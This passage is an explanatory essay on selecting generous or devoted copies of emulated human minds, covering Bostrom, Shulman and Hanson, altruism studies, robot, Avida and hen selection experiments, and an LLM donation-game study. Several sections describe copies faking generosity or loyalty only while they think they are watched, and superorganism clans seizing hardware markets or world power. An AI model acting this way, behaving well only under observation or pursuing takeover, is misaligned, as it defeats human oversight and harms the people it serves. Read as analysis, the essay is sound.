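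Averaging repeated trials reduces the effect of luck. If one trial correlates at 0.5 with the real trait, and each copy's errors are independent of the others', the average of 36 trials correlates at 0.96. The top scorer of 10,000 people would then be about 3.7 standard deviations above average in generosity, nearly as high as if the test were perfect.

But copies of one mind will share many of their errors. They inherit the person's mood at the time of the scan, and they will all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If half of a trial's error is common to every copy, adding copies cannot raise the correlation above about 0.63, and the expected best falls to about 2.4. Testing several scans of the same person, made months apart, would reduce the error due to mood, but this is impossible if the first scan destroys the brain.

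Faking would also produce an error that all the copies share. A person who wants to be copied many times, and knows that the owner copies givers, has a reason to act like a giver. Before the scan, they might resolve to return every dollar until the owner has chosen a template. Each of the 36 copies would start with that resolution, so the owner would see the same false result 36 times.

Owners would have some advantages over an ordinary interviewer. They could hide the test inside a normal working day, or restart a copy that had become suspicious. They could also give the same copy ten versions of a choice, each time with no memory of the others, to see whether its generosity depended on who was watching or how the request was worded. But the copy would still know whatever the candidate knew before the scan, so a candidate who expected hidden tests could plan for them.

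In laboratory experiments on charity, extra income raised people's donations more when it was a windfall than when they had earned it. An owner who handed each copy $20 and asked for it back might therefore overestimate how much the copy would return from its wages. A better trial would pay real wages for real work. A surplus of $20 an hour comes to $40,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, which is a lot to give up just to make a good impression. On fast hardware, even a trial of that length would finish quickly.

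Even then, a copy that expected to be deleted at the end of the trial would have no use for the money, so giving it back would prove little. The trial would be informative only if the copy could spend its surplus on something it wanted, such as a longer life. Short trials are also weak evidence about long careers. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day might be seeing them only once every three or four years of their time. He doubted that owners would know their workers' abilities well unless the tasks were uniform over such long periods.

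It may not matter to the owner whether a worker is sincere. If copies can never tell a trial from a normal day, a faker will keep giving and the owner will still get the money. The owner is in danger if the copies find out that giving no longer affects their future, for example because a new law guarantees that every emulation can keep running. Sincere givers would carry on but the fakers would stop, and if the fakers were all copies of the same template, they might all stop in the same week.

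### How much do people differ in generosity?

These calculations depend on how generous living people are and how stable their generosity is. Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Many people give something, many keep everything, and few give it all. People who give more in one session tend to give more when they play again months later, but the correlation is far from perfect, so a single session is a poor test of how generous someone is.

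Twin studies examine where these differences come from. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genes are probably part of the explanation. In the simplest calculation, correlations of 0.3 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins would mean that genes account for 2 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 20%, of the differences. A figure this low would discourage someone trying to breed generous people. It would matter much less to an owner of emulations, whose copies inherit learned generosity too, though the owner would still need the trait to be stable.

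The most useful recent evidence concerns unusually generous people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos et al., 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 demographically similar controls. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6% of their income, compared with 10.5% for the organ donors and 3.7% for the controls. Both groups of altruists also reported spending more than twice as much time volunteering as the controls.

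These percentages are closer to Bostrom's scenario than they look, because an emulation's surplus may be only a small part of its wage. For example, an emulation that earns $80 and gives back its whole $20 surplus gives away 25% of its income.

| Group | Share of income given | Same share of an $80 wage | As a share of the $20 surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective altruists | 15.6% | $12.46 | 62% |
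| Organ donors | 10.5% | $8.39 | 42% |
| Controls | 3.7% | $2.94 | 15% |

Some of the effective altruists already give more than 25%. The standard deviation of their answers was 18 percentage points, so at least one of them must have reported giving 36% or more. At a wage of $62, the surplus is about 3% of income, less than the control group claimed to give on average.

However, the comparison is too favourable to the emulations. A doctor who gives away a quarter of her salary can still afford a house and a holiday, while an emulation that gives away its surplus has only its upkeep left. People who would give 15% of a comfortable income may give nothing from an income that only covers their basic needs. The figures are also self-reported, and Law and colleagues note in the accepted manuscript that they did not pre-register this part of the analysis.

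The wide spread in giving among the controls would help an owner who is selecting for generosity. The controls gave an average of 3.7% of their income, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Since nobody can give less than nothing, a spread that wide means a few of them must give far more than the rest, and a bell curve will underestimate how much those few give. In Gwern's simulations of the log-normal, a common long-tailed distribution, the largest of 10,000 draws was about 50 times the median. Giving can't follow that distribution all the way up, because nobody can give more than 100% of their income. But Bostrom's remark about the human range looks more plausible for generosity than it would for a trait such as height.

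Finding these people by their past behaviour would be harder. Differences between the three groups accounted for 10% to 18.5% of the variation in results on the study's behavioural tasks. A test that explained the same share would correlate with the behaviour at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The correlation may be lower still in an ordinary pool of candidates, because Law and colleagues deliberately recruited many exceptional people.

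The study also provides some mixed evidence on whether generous people would be good workers. The effective altruists did better than the controls on two reasoning tests and reported enjoying difficult thinking more. But within both groups, people with higher reasoning scores tended to report donating a smaller share of their income. The organ donors showed more concern for other people's feelings than the controls did, while the effective altruists were worse than the controls at identifying emotions in written statements. An owner who copied either kind of altruist would get these traits along with the generosity, and might prefer organ donors for nursing and effective altruists for accounting.

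### Would people who give to strangers give to an employer?

An investor who wants a higher return is a very different recipient from a stranger who needs a kidney. In one of Law and colleagues' tasks, participants chose between keeping a smaller reward and letting someone else have a larger one, and both groups of altruists chose the larger reward for the other person more often than the controls did. In another, participants made 16 choices about dividing money between more and less effective causes, and the altruists favoured the more effective ones. An emulation that hands $20 back to its owner creates no such gain, because the owner receives exactly what the emulation gives up and probably needs it less than many other people do.

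The most committed altruists might therefore be among the worst candidates for Bostrom's investors, because they would give their surplus to malaria charities rather than to the investors. If generosity to strangers has a weak positive correlation of 0.2 with willingness to give to an employer, the most generous of 10,000 people would be only about 0.8 standard deviations above average in that willingness. If the correlation is negative, the investors would do better to pick someone at random.

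Some university and hospital staff donate to their employers when asked, but these are mostly institutions with a public purpose. The nearest equivalent in commercial firms is unpaid overtime, which often has more to do with promotion than generosity, and a copy that will run for one day has no prospect of promotion.

How the employer asks for the gift may matter too. In one set of experiments, people did more for a charity when they could work for it directly than when they earned money and then donated it. This suggests that some emulations would gladly work for nothing but would hesitate to hand back money that was already theirs. A minimum wage would forbid unpaid work, so the employer could only ask them to hand back their wages.

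An owner could avoid searching for unusual altruists by being someone the worker already loves. Very many parents would give their spare earnings to their children, and a copy of a mother would start with her feelings for them. If her children owned the template and the firm, they would need no personality test and would rule out almost no candidates. This would help any owner whom the copies regarded as family, but not an investor who was a stranger to her.

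## Would copies of one person sacrifice themselves for their group?

An emulation's closest family would be the other copies in its clan. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms and expects them to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market. Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks self-interested emulations could get most of the same gains through contracts and trade.

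### What would an employer gain from short-lived workers?

Shulman's argument starts from the fact that nobody works at their best for long, because people get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment as a template, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards.

Suppose a worker is active for 8 hours in every 24 and averages 70% of its peak output while it works. Over the whole day it averages 8/24 × 0.7, or about 23% of its peak. Hardware that always ran fresh copies at their peak would produce about 4.3 times as much. These figures are only an illustration, but Shulman also suggests a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. Most of the gain comes from not running the worker through its evenings and nights. Replacing each copy after a normal eight-hour day would triple output,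 and replacing copies every hour would add another 43%.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that copies lasting a day or less would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects emulations to work about 12 hours a day anyway, so employers would have less idle time to save. With a 12-hour day, copies that last one day would double the output, and fresh copies always at their peak would multiply it by 2.9.

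The gain also depends on how long a worker needs to remember new information. Bostrom suggests that a trained shop assistant or customer service agent might need to remember it for only twenty minutes. An author needs to remember the earlier chapters of a book while writing the later ones. Many jobs fall between these extremes, and copies could leave notes for their successors. If each one-hour copy spent ten minutes reading notes, the gain in the first example would fall from 4.3 times to about 3.6, and 46 minutes of reading would eliminate it.

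For longer jobs, Shulman proposes that one copy learn the background, and that the employer then save that copy and duplicate it to do the separate parts. This would suit a legal case in which a hundred clerks check different contracts against the same facts, but it would work badly for a negotiation, where each conversation depends on the one before. Bostrom also expects employers to run some workers continuously for years, because workers who forget everything each evening never improve.

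### Do short-lived workers have to be devoted?

An owner who may delete copies at will doesn't need their agreement, though willing copies save the owner the trouble of overcoming resistance. Willingness matters much more if the law forbids deleting an emulation without its consent. A firm that started one new copy a day would then have 365 former workers to support after a year if they all refused deletion, but none if they all agreed to it.

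Hanson's Overcoming Bias post offers a solution that he thinks would need much less selection than devotion to a group would. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, for example that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. He compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Such a system would still favour people who accept these terms peacefully. Whatever the agreement is worth as consent, it would depend on someone enforcing it rather than on the copy's love for its clan.

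Retirement could replace some of the deletions. In his book, Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand retirees at a thousandth of normal speed would cost as much as one worker. The firm with 365 former workers would pay 37% of one worker's upkeep to support them all. If it started a new copy every hour, it would have 8,760 retirees after a year, costing nearly as much as nine workers. So the firm could afford to replace workers daily even if they insisted on living, but hourly replacement would require deletion or much slower retirement. Hanson seems right that neither schedule requires a superorganism, as long as copies keep their agreements or someone can enforce them.

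### Would training many copies favour a single clan?

Shulman thinks better training could matter more than the one-time gain from having copies work at their peak. A group could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best as the next template, and delete the rest. It could also change the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most of these changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so experiments on this scale would depend on deleting the failures.

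If each round of training raised output by 5%, thirty rounds would multiply it by 4.3, as much as the whole gain from always working at peak. More rounds would increase it further, at least for a while. In his book, Hanson predicts that minds will grow inflexible as they gain experience and become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries. Thirty rounds of five years each would take 150 years of a mind's working life. A group could instead apply its best teaching methods to a younger copy, but that copy would lack everything the older one had learned. Rivals could also adopt any method that worked on everybody, so Shulman expects superorganisms to gain most from methods that work only on their own members.

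Here, willing deletion has a clearer advantage over contracts. Retiring a million unsuccessful trainees at a thousandth of normal speed would cost as much as running a thousand workers, and every new round would add the same cost again.

Hanson's most convincing objection is that relying on one template would reduce innovation. When copies adapt to different tasks, it may be hard to combine what they have learned into a single mind. The copy with the best average performance across all the tasks may also be much worse at each one than a specialist.

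The earlier figures for choosing among 10,000 people show how large this loss could be. The best person at one skill should be 3.85 standard deviations above average. A group that needs ten skills might instead choose the person with the best average score. That person should be only about 1.2 standard deviations above average in a typical skill if the skills are independent, or about 2.9 if every pair of skills correlates at 0.5. If each standard deviation is worth $10 an hour, using one template for all ten jobs costs about $26 an hour per job with independent skills, or $10 with correlated ones.

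Bostrom suggests sending copies of one talented person into different training programmes, so that one learns accounting and another electrical engineering. They would have different skills but the same talents. A superorganism could also include copies of several people, because it is defined by its members' commitment to a common goal. But it would then have to find, say, ten excellent specialists who would all die for the same cause.

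### How would a group keep its members loyal?

The methods that improve a worker's skill could also produce trustworthy motives. Shulman suggests that a group could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. What it learned would apply to every new copy of the same saved state. A copy's motives can also change with experience, which is called value drift. To prevent this, members of a superorganism would agree to be reset after a limited time.

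Suppose a copy has a one in 1,000 chance each day of turning against its group. If copies ran continuously, 31% would have turned within a year. With daily resets, a group of a million would still have about 1,000 disloyal members on a typical day, but each would have less than a day to act and couldn't spend months recruiting others. The risk on a copy's first day might be lower than this, because a fresh copy is still close to the state the group tested.

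Resets can't correct a weakness already in the template. If an argument persuaded one copy to desert, it would probably persuade other copies too, including the replacement. The reset would also erase the copy's memory of the argument, so the group would need to record the danger elsewhere. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations they can't tell from reality, and thinks this would make them especially loyal whenever something unusual happened. Like faked generosity, that loyalty might vanish if a copy became certain that nobody was watching.

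In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson also argues that maintaining shared values takes a lot of resources. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and as the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too. He suspects that Shulman instead thinks of values as something like a small file that every part of a large mind could use.

This objection hardly applies to short-lived workers. Exact copying reproduces the whole mind, so nobody has to isolate its values to preserve them. A million customer service agents who are reset every day would keep the same values at little extra cost. But an emulation that had managed a port for ten years would have changed in many ways, and resetting it to restore its original loyalties would also erase what it had learned about the port.

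Hanson's remaining concern is that more loyalty might mean less mental agility. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so he expects any further increase in loyalty to make something else worse. He gives no measurements, and our ancestors rarely lived in teams of exact copies, so evolution may not have produced the best balance for such teams. An owner could also look for someone who was already both loyal and mentally agile. The loss of agility is therefore less certain than the loss of specialised skill.

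### Why might a selfish person want unselfish copies?

Copying a person does not by itself give the copies a common goal. Bostrom points out that if Bob is selfish, he and his copy will each look out for themselves. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a page of rough notes, lists the fictional character Doris Finch as a warning, because her duplicates cheat one another.

Shulman gives a reason why even a selfish person might try to prevent this. Suppose A is about to split into two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both because both will be her future selves. Later, B has a chance to give up one hour of running time to save C three hours. If B cares only about itself, it will refuse, and the two copies will be worse off by two hours in total. A therefore has a selfish reason to train herself before the split so that each copy will care about the other as much as itself, because B will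 then help C.

A has to train herself to care about her copies before she splits into B and C. Afterwards, a selfish B would gain nothing by learning to care about C unless C did the same. The training would make B care about C, but not about an employer or another clan. B might accept deletion to save C from something worse, but not necessarily to give the firm a fresher worker.

A could instead make a contract that required each copy to give up an hour whenever it would save the other three. This would work for situations that she could foresee and describe. People could already promise one another such general help, but apart from marriage and insurance they seldom do, perhaps because such promises are hard to write and enforce. Copies would have more reason to trust each other from the start, and Hanson predicts in his book that emulations will trust their clans more than people trust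 their families or identical twins.

### What does Hamilton's rule predict?

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping relatives even when it harms the helper. According to Hamilton's rule, such behaviour spreads if r × B > C, where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5 and first cousins 0.125, so selection would favour dying to save more than two siblings or more than eight cousins, if everyone involved had the same prospects of having offspring.

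Exact copies have a relatedness (r) of 1, so helping spreads whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. For emulations, both can be counted in copies. If a tired emulation could earn enough to pay for 10 more copies of itself, while a fresh copy on the same hardware could pay for 12, selection would favour the tired emulation giving up its place. If r were only 0.5, the fresh copy would have to pay for more than 20.

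Strictly, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the trait. For emulations, that trait can be learned. If value drift left one in five members of a small clan without the trait, and nobody outside the clan had it, r would be about 0.8. The return on each donated dollar in the earlier comparison of gifts corresponds to r × B divided by C, and givers spread when it is greater than 1.

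The rule predicts which dispositions would spread if some emulations had them, not what a scanned person would want. Identical twins also have an r of 1, but very few would die to give their twin a slightly better career. Human feelings toward family evolved mostly among less closely related people, and a scan would copy those feelings unchanged. The first copies of an ordinary person would probably want to live, however closely related they were.

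Shulman thinks that some people alive today would make copies willing to sacrifice themselves. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so many times over if other copies could carry on her life and commitments. Other people might regard a copy's deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out. If employers scanned some of these people, and more productive emulations were copied more, this willingness could spread under Hamilton's rule.

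High relatedness alone isn't enough to produce self-sacrifice in animals either. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. Aphids can reproduce by cloning, and some species have soldiers that die defending their colony, but most have none. The benefit of sacrifice must also be large, which is why so much of Shulman's argument concerns productivity.

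Bodies also pass on genes only through eggs and sperm, which limits cheating by other cells. A clan that made copies only from its template would have similar protection. A worker that began putting its own survival first would leave no descendants, unless it escaped and found hardware of its own.

### Could superorganisms outbid everyone else?

Shulman expects superorganisms to take over a competitive market by bidding up the price of hardware. Suppose an hour of work at peak productivity sells for $10. An emulation that works 8 hours a day at 70% of its peak earns $56 a day, so it can pay at most $2.33 for each of the 24 hours it runs. Fresh copies that are always at their peak earn $240 a day on the same hardware and can pay up to $10 an hour. Once the price rises above $2.33, the first emulation can no longer pay for the hardware it needs to run.

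But self-interested workers who accept one-hour contracts, and keep to them, could also pay up to $10, so a superorganism needs another advantage over them. Bostrom suggests that fanatically devoted members would avoid office politics and need less supervision. If a rival firm spent 5% of its output on supervision, it could bid only $9.50, and the superorganism could take all the hardware by bidding slightly more.

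When everyone earns close to subsistence, a group that captures 95% of the gains may still lose to one that captures all of them. This weakens Hanson's claim that contracts would capture most of the gains. But if devotion or a shared template made workers 6% less productive, the superorganism would be the one to go out of business. The outcome depends on small differences that nobody can yet estimate.

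Shulman sees another advantage in devoted copies, which is that they could limit copying. In the earlier example of translators, the best clan could charge just under $6 for work that cost it $5. About 6,700 copies would earn a profit of roughly $6,700 an hour, which could pay for further training. But each copy would be tempted to make and sell more copies of itself, and this competition would push the price down to $5. Devoted copies would hold back without patents or courts. Hanson answers on Overcoming Bias that emulations would need property law anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and that applying the same law inside a clan would add little to the cost.

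Emulations might also be loyal to someone other than their clan. Caplan, writing on Econlib, objects that robot-like emulations would belong to their human owners' teams and would have no reason to form clans. Employers might even find clan loyalty harmful. Hanson predicts that favouritism among copies will be a bigger problem than family favouritism is today, and that emulations will need strong rules against it. If so, employers would prefer workers who were loyal to the firm, and could use Shulman's tests and resets to get them.

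### Could a superorganism grow beyond a team?

Hanson and Shulman disagree less about teams than about larger groups. Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post accepting that all the workers who do a certain range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensely trained emulation. These copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better. Hanson's objections about specialised skills and the drawbacks of shared values hardly apply to a thousand customer service agents who are copied from one template, do the same job and need little memory.

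They matter more as a group grows, because a larger group needs more trades, more local knowledge and more workers with long memories. Hanson observes that successful species and organisations share values strongly within a single brain or team, but much less across a species or nation. If emulations made sharing values more worthwhile, he would expect the groups that share them to be somewhat larger, but he sees no reason for those groups to span the world. The historical pattern is imperfect evidence, since no nation has been able to copy its most loyal citizens. But a nation that could copy them would still have to combine what the different copies learn.

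Shulman's argument for very large groups relies partly on war. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, though the victim could retaliate and kill 90% of the attackers. Self-concerned individuals on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware, so it might be much more willing to attack. Hanson accepts that coordination is very valuable in war but doubts that it requires shared values. Human armies have long coordinated large numbers of people through pay, discipline and law.

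Economic growth could also give one power control. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one with superorganisms doubles its economy every two weeks while the other takes three. After six months, its economy would be about 20 times as large. But if superorganisms gave a country only a one-time 4.3-fold gain in output, that would be equal to about two doublings, which a country that doubled every three weeks could match in a little over six weeks. Shulman's prediction therefore depends much more on continued improvement through training than on the gain from keeping workers fresh.

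A superorganism might gain power over the world without employing most of the world's population. Shulman suggests copying a tested emulation billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and regularly resetting the copies. Some copies might also serve as treaty inspectors. Everyone else could go on trading out of self-interest. Hanson's concerns about innovation and specialised skill matter less for police patrols than for engineering. He also predicts in his book that strong central rulers will be more feasible among emulations, partly because such rulers can put short-lived copies in positions of trust. The rulers would be harder to keep loyal, because whoever chose the templates and decided when to replace them would need to remember last year's events, and so couldn't be reset daily to prevent value drift.

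## What have experiments on selection for giving shown?

No emulated people exist to test these arguments on, but researchers have selected for generosity, or something close to it, in simulated robots, self-copying computer programs, hens and language models. None of these experiments tests Bostrom's scenario directly, because none included workers who handed money to an owner. Each tests part of the reasoning behind it, such as whether clones come to share with one another.

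| Population | What passed to the next generation | Who or what selected | Who received the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated robots | 33 numbers that fixed a robot's behaviour | A program, in proportion to food points | The other robots in the group |
| Digital organisms | A program of 100 instructions | Competition for space | Neighbours that met some condition |
| Hens | Genes | A breeder, who compared whole families | Cagemates, and the farmer |
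| Language-model agents | Written strategies | A rule that kept the top half of earners | Agents the giver would not meet again |

### Robots that shared with their clones

Hamilton's rule predicts that exact copies will help one another whenever the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Biologists struggle to test the rule precisely in animals because they can rarely measure either quantity. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by simulating small wheeled robots and setting the costs and benefits themselves.

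Each group of eight robots searched an arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of c or give it up, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of b. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and one of its three outputs determined whether the robot shared. The connections started with random strengths. After each generation, a program picked robots to copy, with odds proportional to the points they had kept or received from others. The program did not pick robots for being generous, so the experiment resembles a competitive market more than an owner choosing templates.

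Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. A group of eight identical robots has a relatedness (r) of 1. If seven robots are clones and the eighth is different, 42 of the 56 possible giver-receiver pairs are clones of each other, so r is 0.75. Other mixtures gave values of about 0.54 and 0.25, and random groups gave zero. The researchers combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations.

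Sharing spread whenever r was greater than c/b, as the rule predicts. When a shared item was worth four times as much to the group as to its finder (c/b = 0.25), groups with an r of 0.75 ended up sharing nearly all their food. When r was 0.25 and c/b was 0.75, groups shared almost none. Unrelated robots hardly shared even when sharing multiplied an item's value by 100.

Chance made little difference to most of these results. The 20 populations in each treatment started with random genomes and usually finished with similar levels of sharing. They varied widely only when r equalled c/b, so that sharing had no net advantage or disadvantage. The average then stayed near its starting value of one half, but the standardised variance between populations was more than ten times as high as in the other treatments. In a clan of exact copies, where r is close to 1, chance should therefore matter much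 only if the benefit of helping barely exceeds the cost.

The robots also provide some evidence on Hanson's suspicion that extra loyalty would make something else worse. Waibel and colleagues made single mutations in about 4,000 evolved robots from each of two treatments. Of the mutations that changed how much a robot shared, 39% in one treatment and 44% in the other also changed how much food it collected, so the two traits were partly linked. Selection still produced robots that were good at both, although a human mind has far more traits that could be linked.

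Other robot experiments also found more cooperation between related robots. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, describes work by Waibel's team in which some food tokens were too heavy for one robot to push. Related robots cooperated to push the heavy tokens at a cost to themselves, while unrelated robots went for the light ones. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots without memory worked in pairs. Helping rose to high levels when each robot's partner was its clone. When partners were unrelated, helping stayed very low in all ten simulations, and the best robots helped less often than robots that couldn't see their partner would have helped by accident.

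The clones couldn't remember favours, so they could not have been repaying them. Biologists still argue about the wider theory behind Hamilton's rule, but their dispute doesn't change what happened in these simulations. Wild and West (2026) defend the theory against recent critics in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*.

### Digital organisms that evolved rules for helping

The robots could not choose whom to help, but a clan might have to decide which copies still deserve its money. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied rules for choosing whom to help. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each trial started with 3,600 identical organisms that could only reproduce. Mutations could then add instructions for donating energy, and the donated energy let the recipient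 run faster and so reproduce sooner. Each donation took five units of energy from the giver and gave the recipient 50. An organism could make at most 100 donations.

An instruction to donate to random neighbours did worse than one that had no effect. An instruction to donate to parents and offspring spread until the average organism made nearly 100 donations. When the researchers added an instruction to donate only to neighbours whose genomes were at least 85% the same, organisms used it about 90 times each and used the parent-and-offspring instruction fewer than ten times. Selection favoured the instruction that more accurately found other organisms with the same instructions for giving.

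Biologists use the term "green beard" for a gene that both marks its carriers and makes them help others with the mark. Clune and colleagues created a version that donated only to neighbours that had made at least one donation of this kind. It never helped organisms that had made none, but surprisingly, it lost to the similarity rule. This was because one donation was enough to qualify for everyone else's help, so the most successful organisms gave once and then stopped.

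Raising the entry requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations raised giving to about that level and hardly any further. With a requirement of 100, the green-beard rule beat its rivals. A rule of donating only to organisms that gave exactly as often as the donor also beat its rivals. Under that rule, giving rose close to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations.

An owner of emulations could make the same mistake by setting a pass mark. Suppose the owner runs every emulation that returns at least $5 of its $20 surplus, and lets it spend the rest on copies of itself. Emulations that return exactly $5 will multiply fastest, and the owner will end up with a workforce that gives the minimum. Requiring the whole $20 would prevent this. Ranking emulations by how much they return would also prevent it, provided the owner's preference for the biggest givers outweighed the extra copies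 that smaller givers could buy.

Rules based on kinship didn't need to set a minimum level of generosity for recipients, because close relatives were similarly generous. Clune and colleagues explain how this also limits cheating. A slightly less generous organism gains an advantage over its closest relatives and gradually replaces them. Its descendants can then rely only on one another, and more generous families outgrow them. Emulated clans would have this protection only if each branch mostly supported itself instead of drawing on a shared fund.

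A clan would have to decide how different a copy can become before it stops counting as a relative. *Suicidal selection* (2019) addresses a similar question in a later Avida experiment on organisms that die for their kin. Organisms that count too many others as kin benefit cheats that would never sacrifice themselves, while those that count too few exclude useful mutants, including some that would make the sacrifice. A clan would face this choice with the long-serving port manager, who might have become less loyal or only more experienced.

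Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials of each experiment, and their averages are precise. But every trial started from the same organism and differed only in its random events. The results therefore show that these rules can evolve repeatedly from one starting organism, but not what would happen with others.

### Hens that stopped killing their cagemates

Hens in crowded cages often peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers trim their beaks to reduce the damage. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to change the hens themselves through breeding. Beginning in 1982, he housed the daughters of each cockerel together, then kept or rejected each family based on how the group did as a whole. Muir's experiment is closer to an owner picking templates than either computer experiment is, because a person with a commercial purpose chose which birds would reproduce.

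*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the drop by the third. Yearly egg production per hen originally caged rose from 91 to 237, mainly because more hens lived to lay, but also because hens laid more often.

Selecting whole groups can succeed where selecting individuals fails because one animal's success may reduce another's. Suppose a calm hen lays five eggs a week. A bully lays six, but reduces each cagemate's output by half an egg. A cage of nine calm hens produces 45 eggs, and a cage with one bully produces 42. A breeder who takes the best layer from each cage will pick the bully, but a cage of nine bullies produces only 18 eggs, two per hen. Comparing the output of whole cages will lead the breeder to pick the calm hens instead.

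ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* presents Muir's work as a comparison of these two methods, selecting the best hen from each cage and selecting the best cages. The mortality figures above come from a different comparison, in which Muir's control group was unselected hens living alone. Of those hens, 9.1% died in a year.

The popular version has some support. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes earlier work in which individual selection from the same founding stock reduced the hens' survival. The individually selected birds pecked one another's feathers heavily and laid fewer eggs, while the group-selected birds had nearly perfect plumage.

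Muir also compared his hens with a commercial strain. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* (1994) that after about 30 weeks with untrimmed beaks, 40% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 4% of his. Poultry have usually been bred by individual selection, so this fits the theory, though the strains also had different ancestors. In the same article, a spokeswoman for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals objected that farmers should have built humane housing instead. Results from Muir's control group support her on the practical point, because moving ordinary hens into separate cages reduced deaths about as much as his breeding programme did.

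*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a 2014 review, describes two examples besides hens. In flour beetles, population size responded to selection among groups but not to selection among individuals. An experiment on the leaf area of a small plant had the same result. The beetle groups were random mixtures, so group selection doesn't always require groups of relatives.

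Selection can work much faster among relatives, however. In the 2013 quail experiment, Muir and colleagues selected for weight at 43 days and counted any bird that died before then as weighing nothing. They used the same statistical method for all the birds, but housed some with relatives and others with birds from different families. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, or about 22 grams compared with 2 over 17 rounds. Mortality was also lower in the family cages, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

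The housing mattered because the method scored each bird partly by its relatives' weights. An aggressive family housed together injured its own members and so lowered its own score, while in a mixed cage the injuries lowered other families' scores.

An owner of emulations could use this by testing each candidate in a team made up only of its copies. A candidate who succeeds by taking credit from colleagues might look like the best member of a mixed team, but in a team of copies, they could take credit only from each other. The test would not show how a candidate treats strangers, but it would suit an owner who planned to staff a whole department with copies of one emulation.

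Muir and colleagues also describe a drawback of selecting whole families. Fewer families contribute to the next generation, which causes inbreeding and the accidental loss of useful genes. Exact copies can't suffer from inbreeding, but an owner who kept only the few best clans would lose any skill found only in the others.

The selected hens did less harm to their cagemates but didn't give anything up for them, so their new trait also fell short of generosity. Muir bred only one selected line, so his figures can't show how much the outcome depended on the founding birds.

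### Language-model agents that passed on advice

Starting conditions seem to have mattered in an experiment with language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game for ten generations. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the results are best read as a record of how the older ones behaved.

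Each agent started with 10 units and wrote a one-sentence strategy. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could donate to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never return a favour directly. But donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, along with a short chain of earlier donations. At the end, the six richest agents continued to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own versions.

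Generosity could make everyone much richer. If nobody donated, each agent would finish with 10 units. If everyone always donated everything, half the agents would hold 30 units after the first round, and this amount would double in each of the next 11 rounds, for a final average of 30,720 units per agent. But any single agent could do better in the short run by keeping what it had.

Claude agents became more cooperative in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five. Some Gemini groups improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. The first generation donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need a minimum level of initial generosity to develop.

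Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting figures one time in ten. A threshold is still plausible, because these agents depended on reputation. A donation was likely to benefit the donor only if later partners noticed and rewarded it, which they would do only if enough of them already followed a suitable strategy. For the robots, the value of a shared item didn't depend on how many others shared, which may be why their starting genomes mattered so little.

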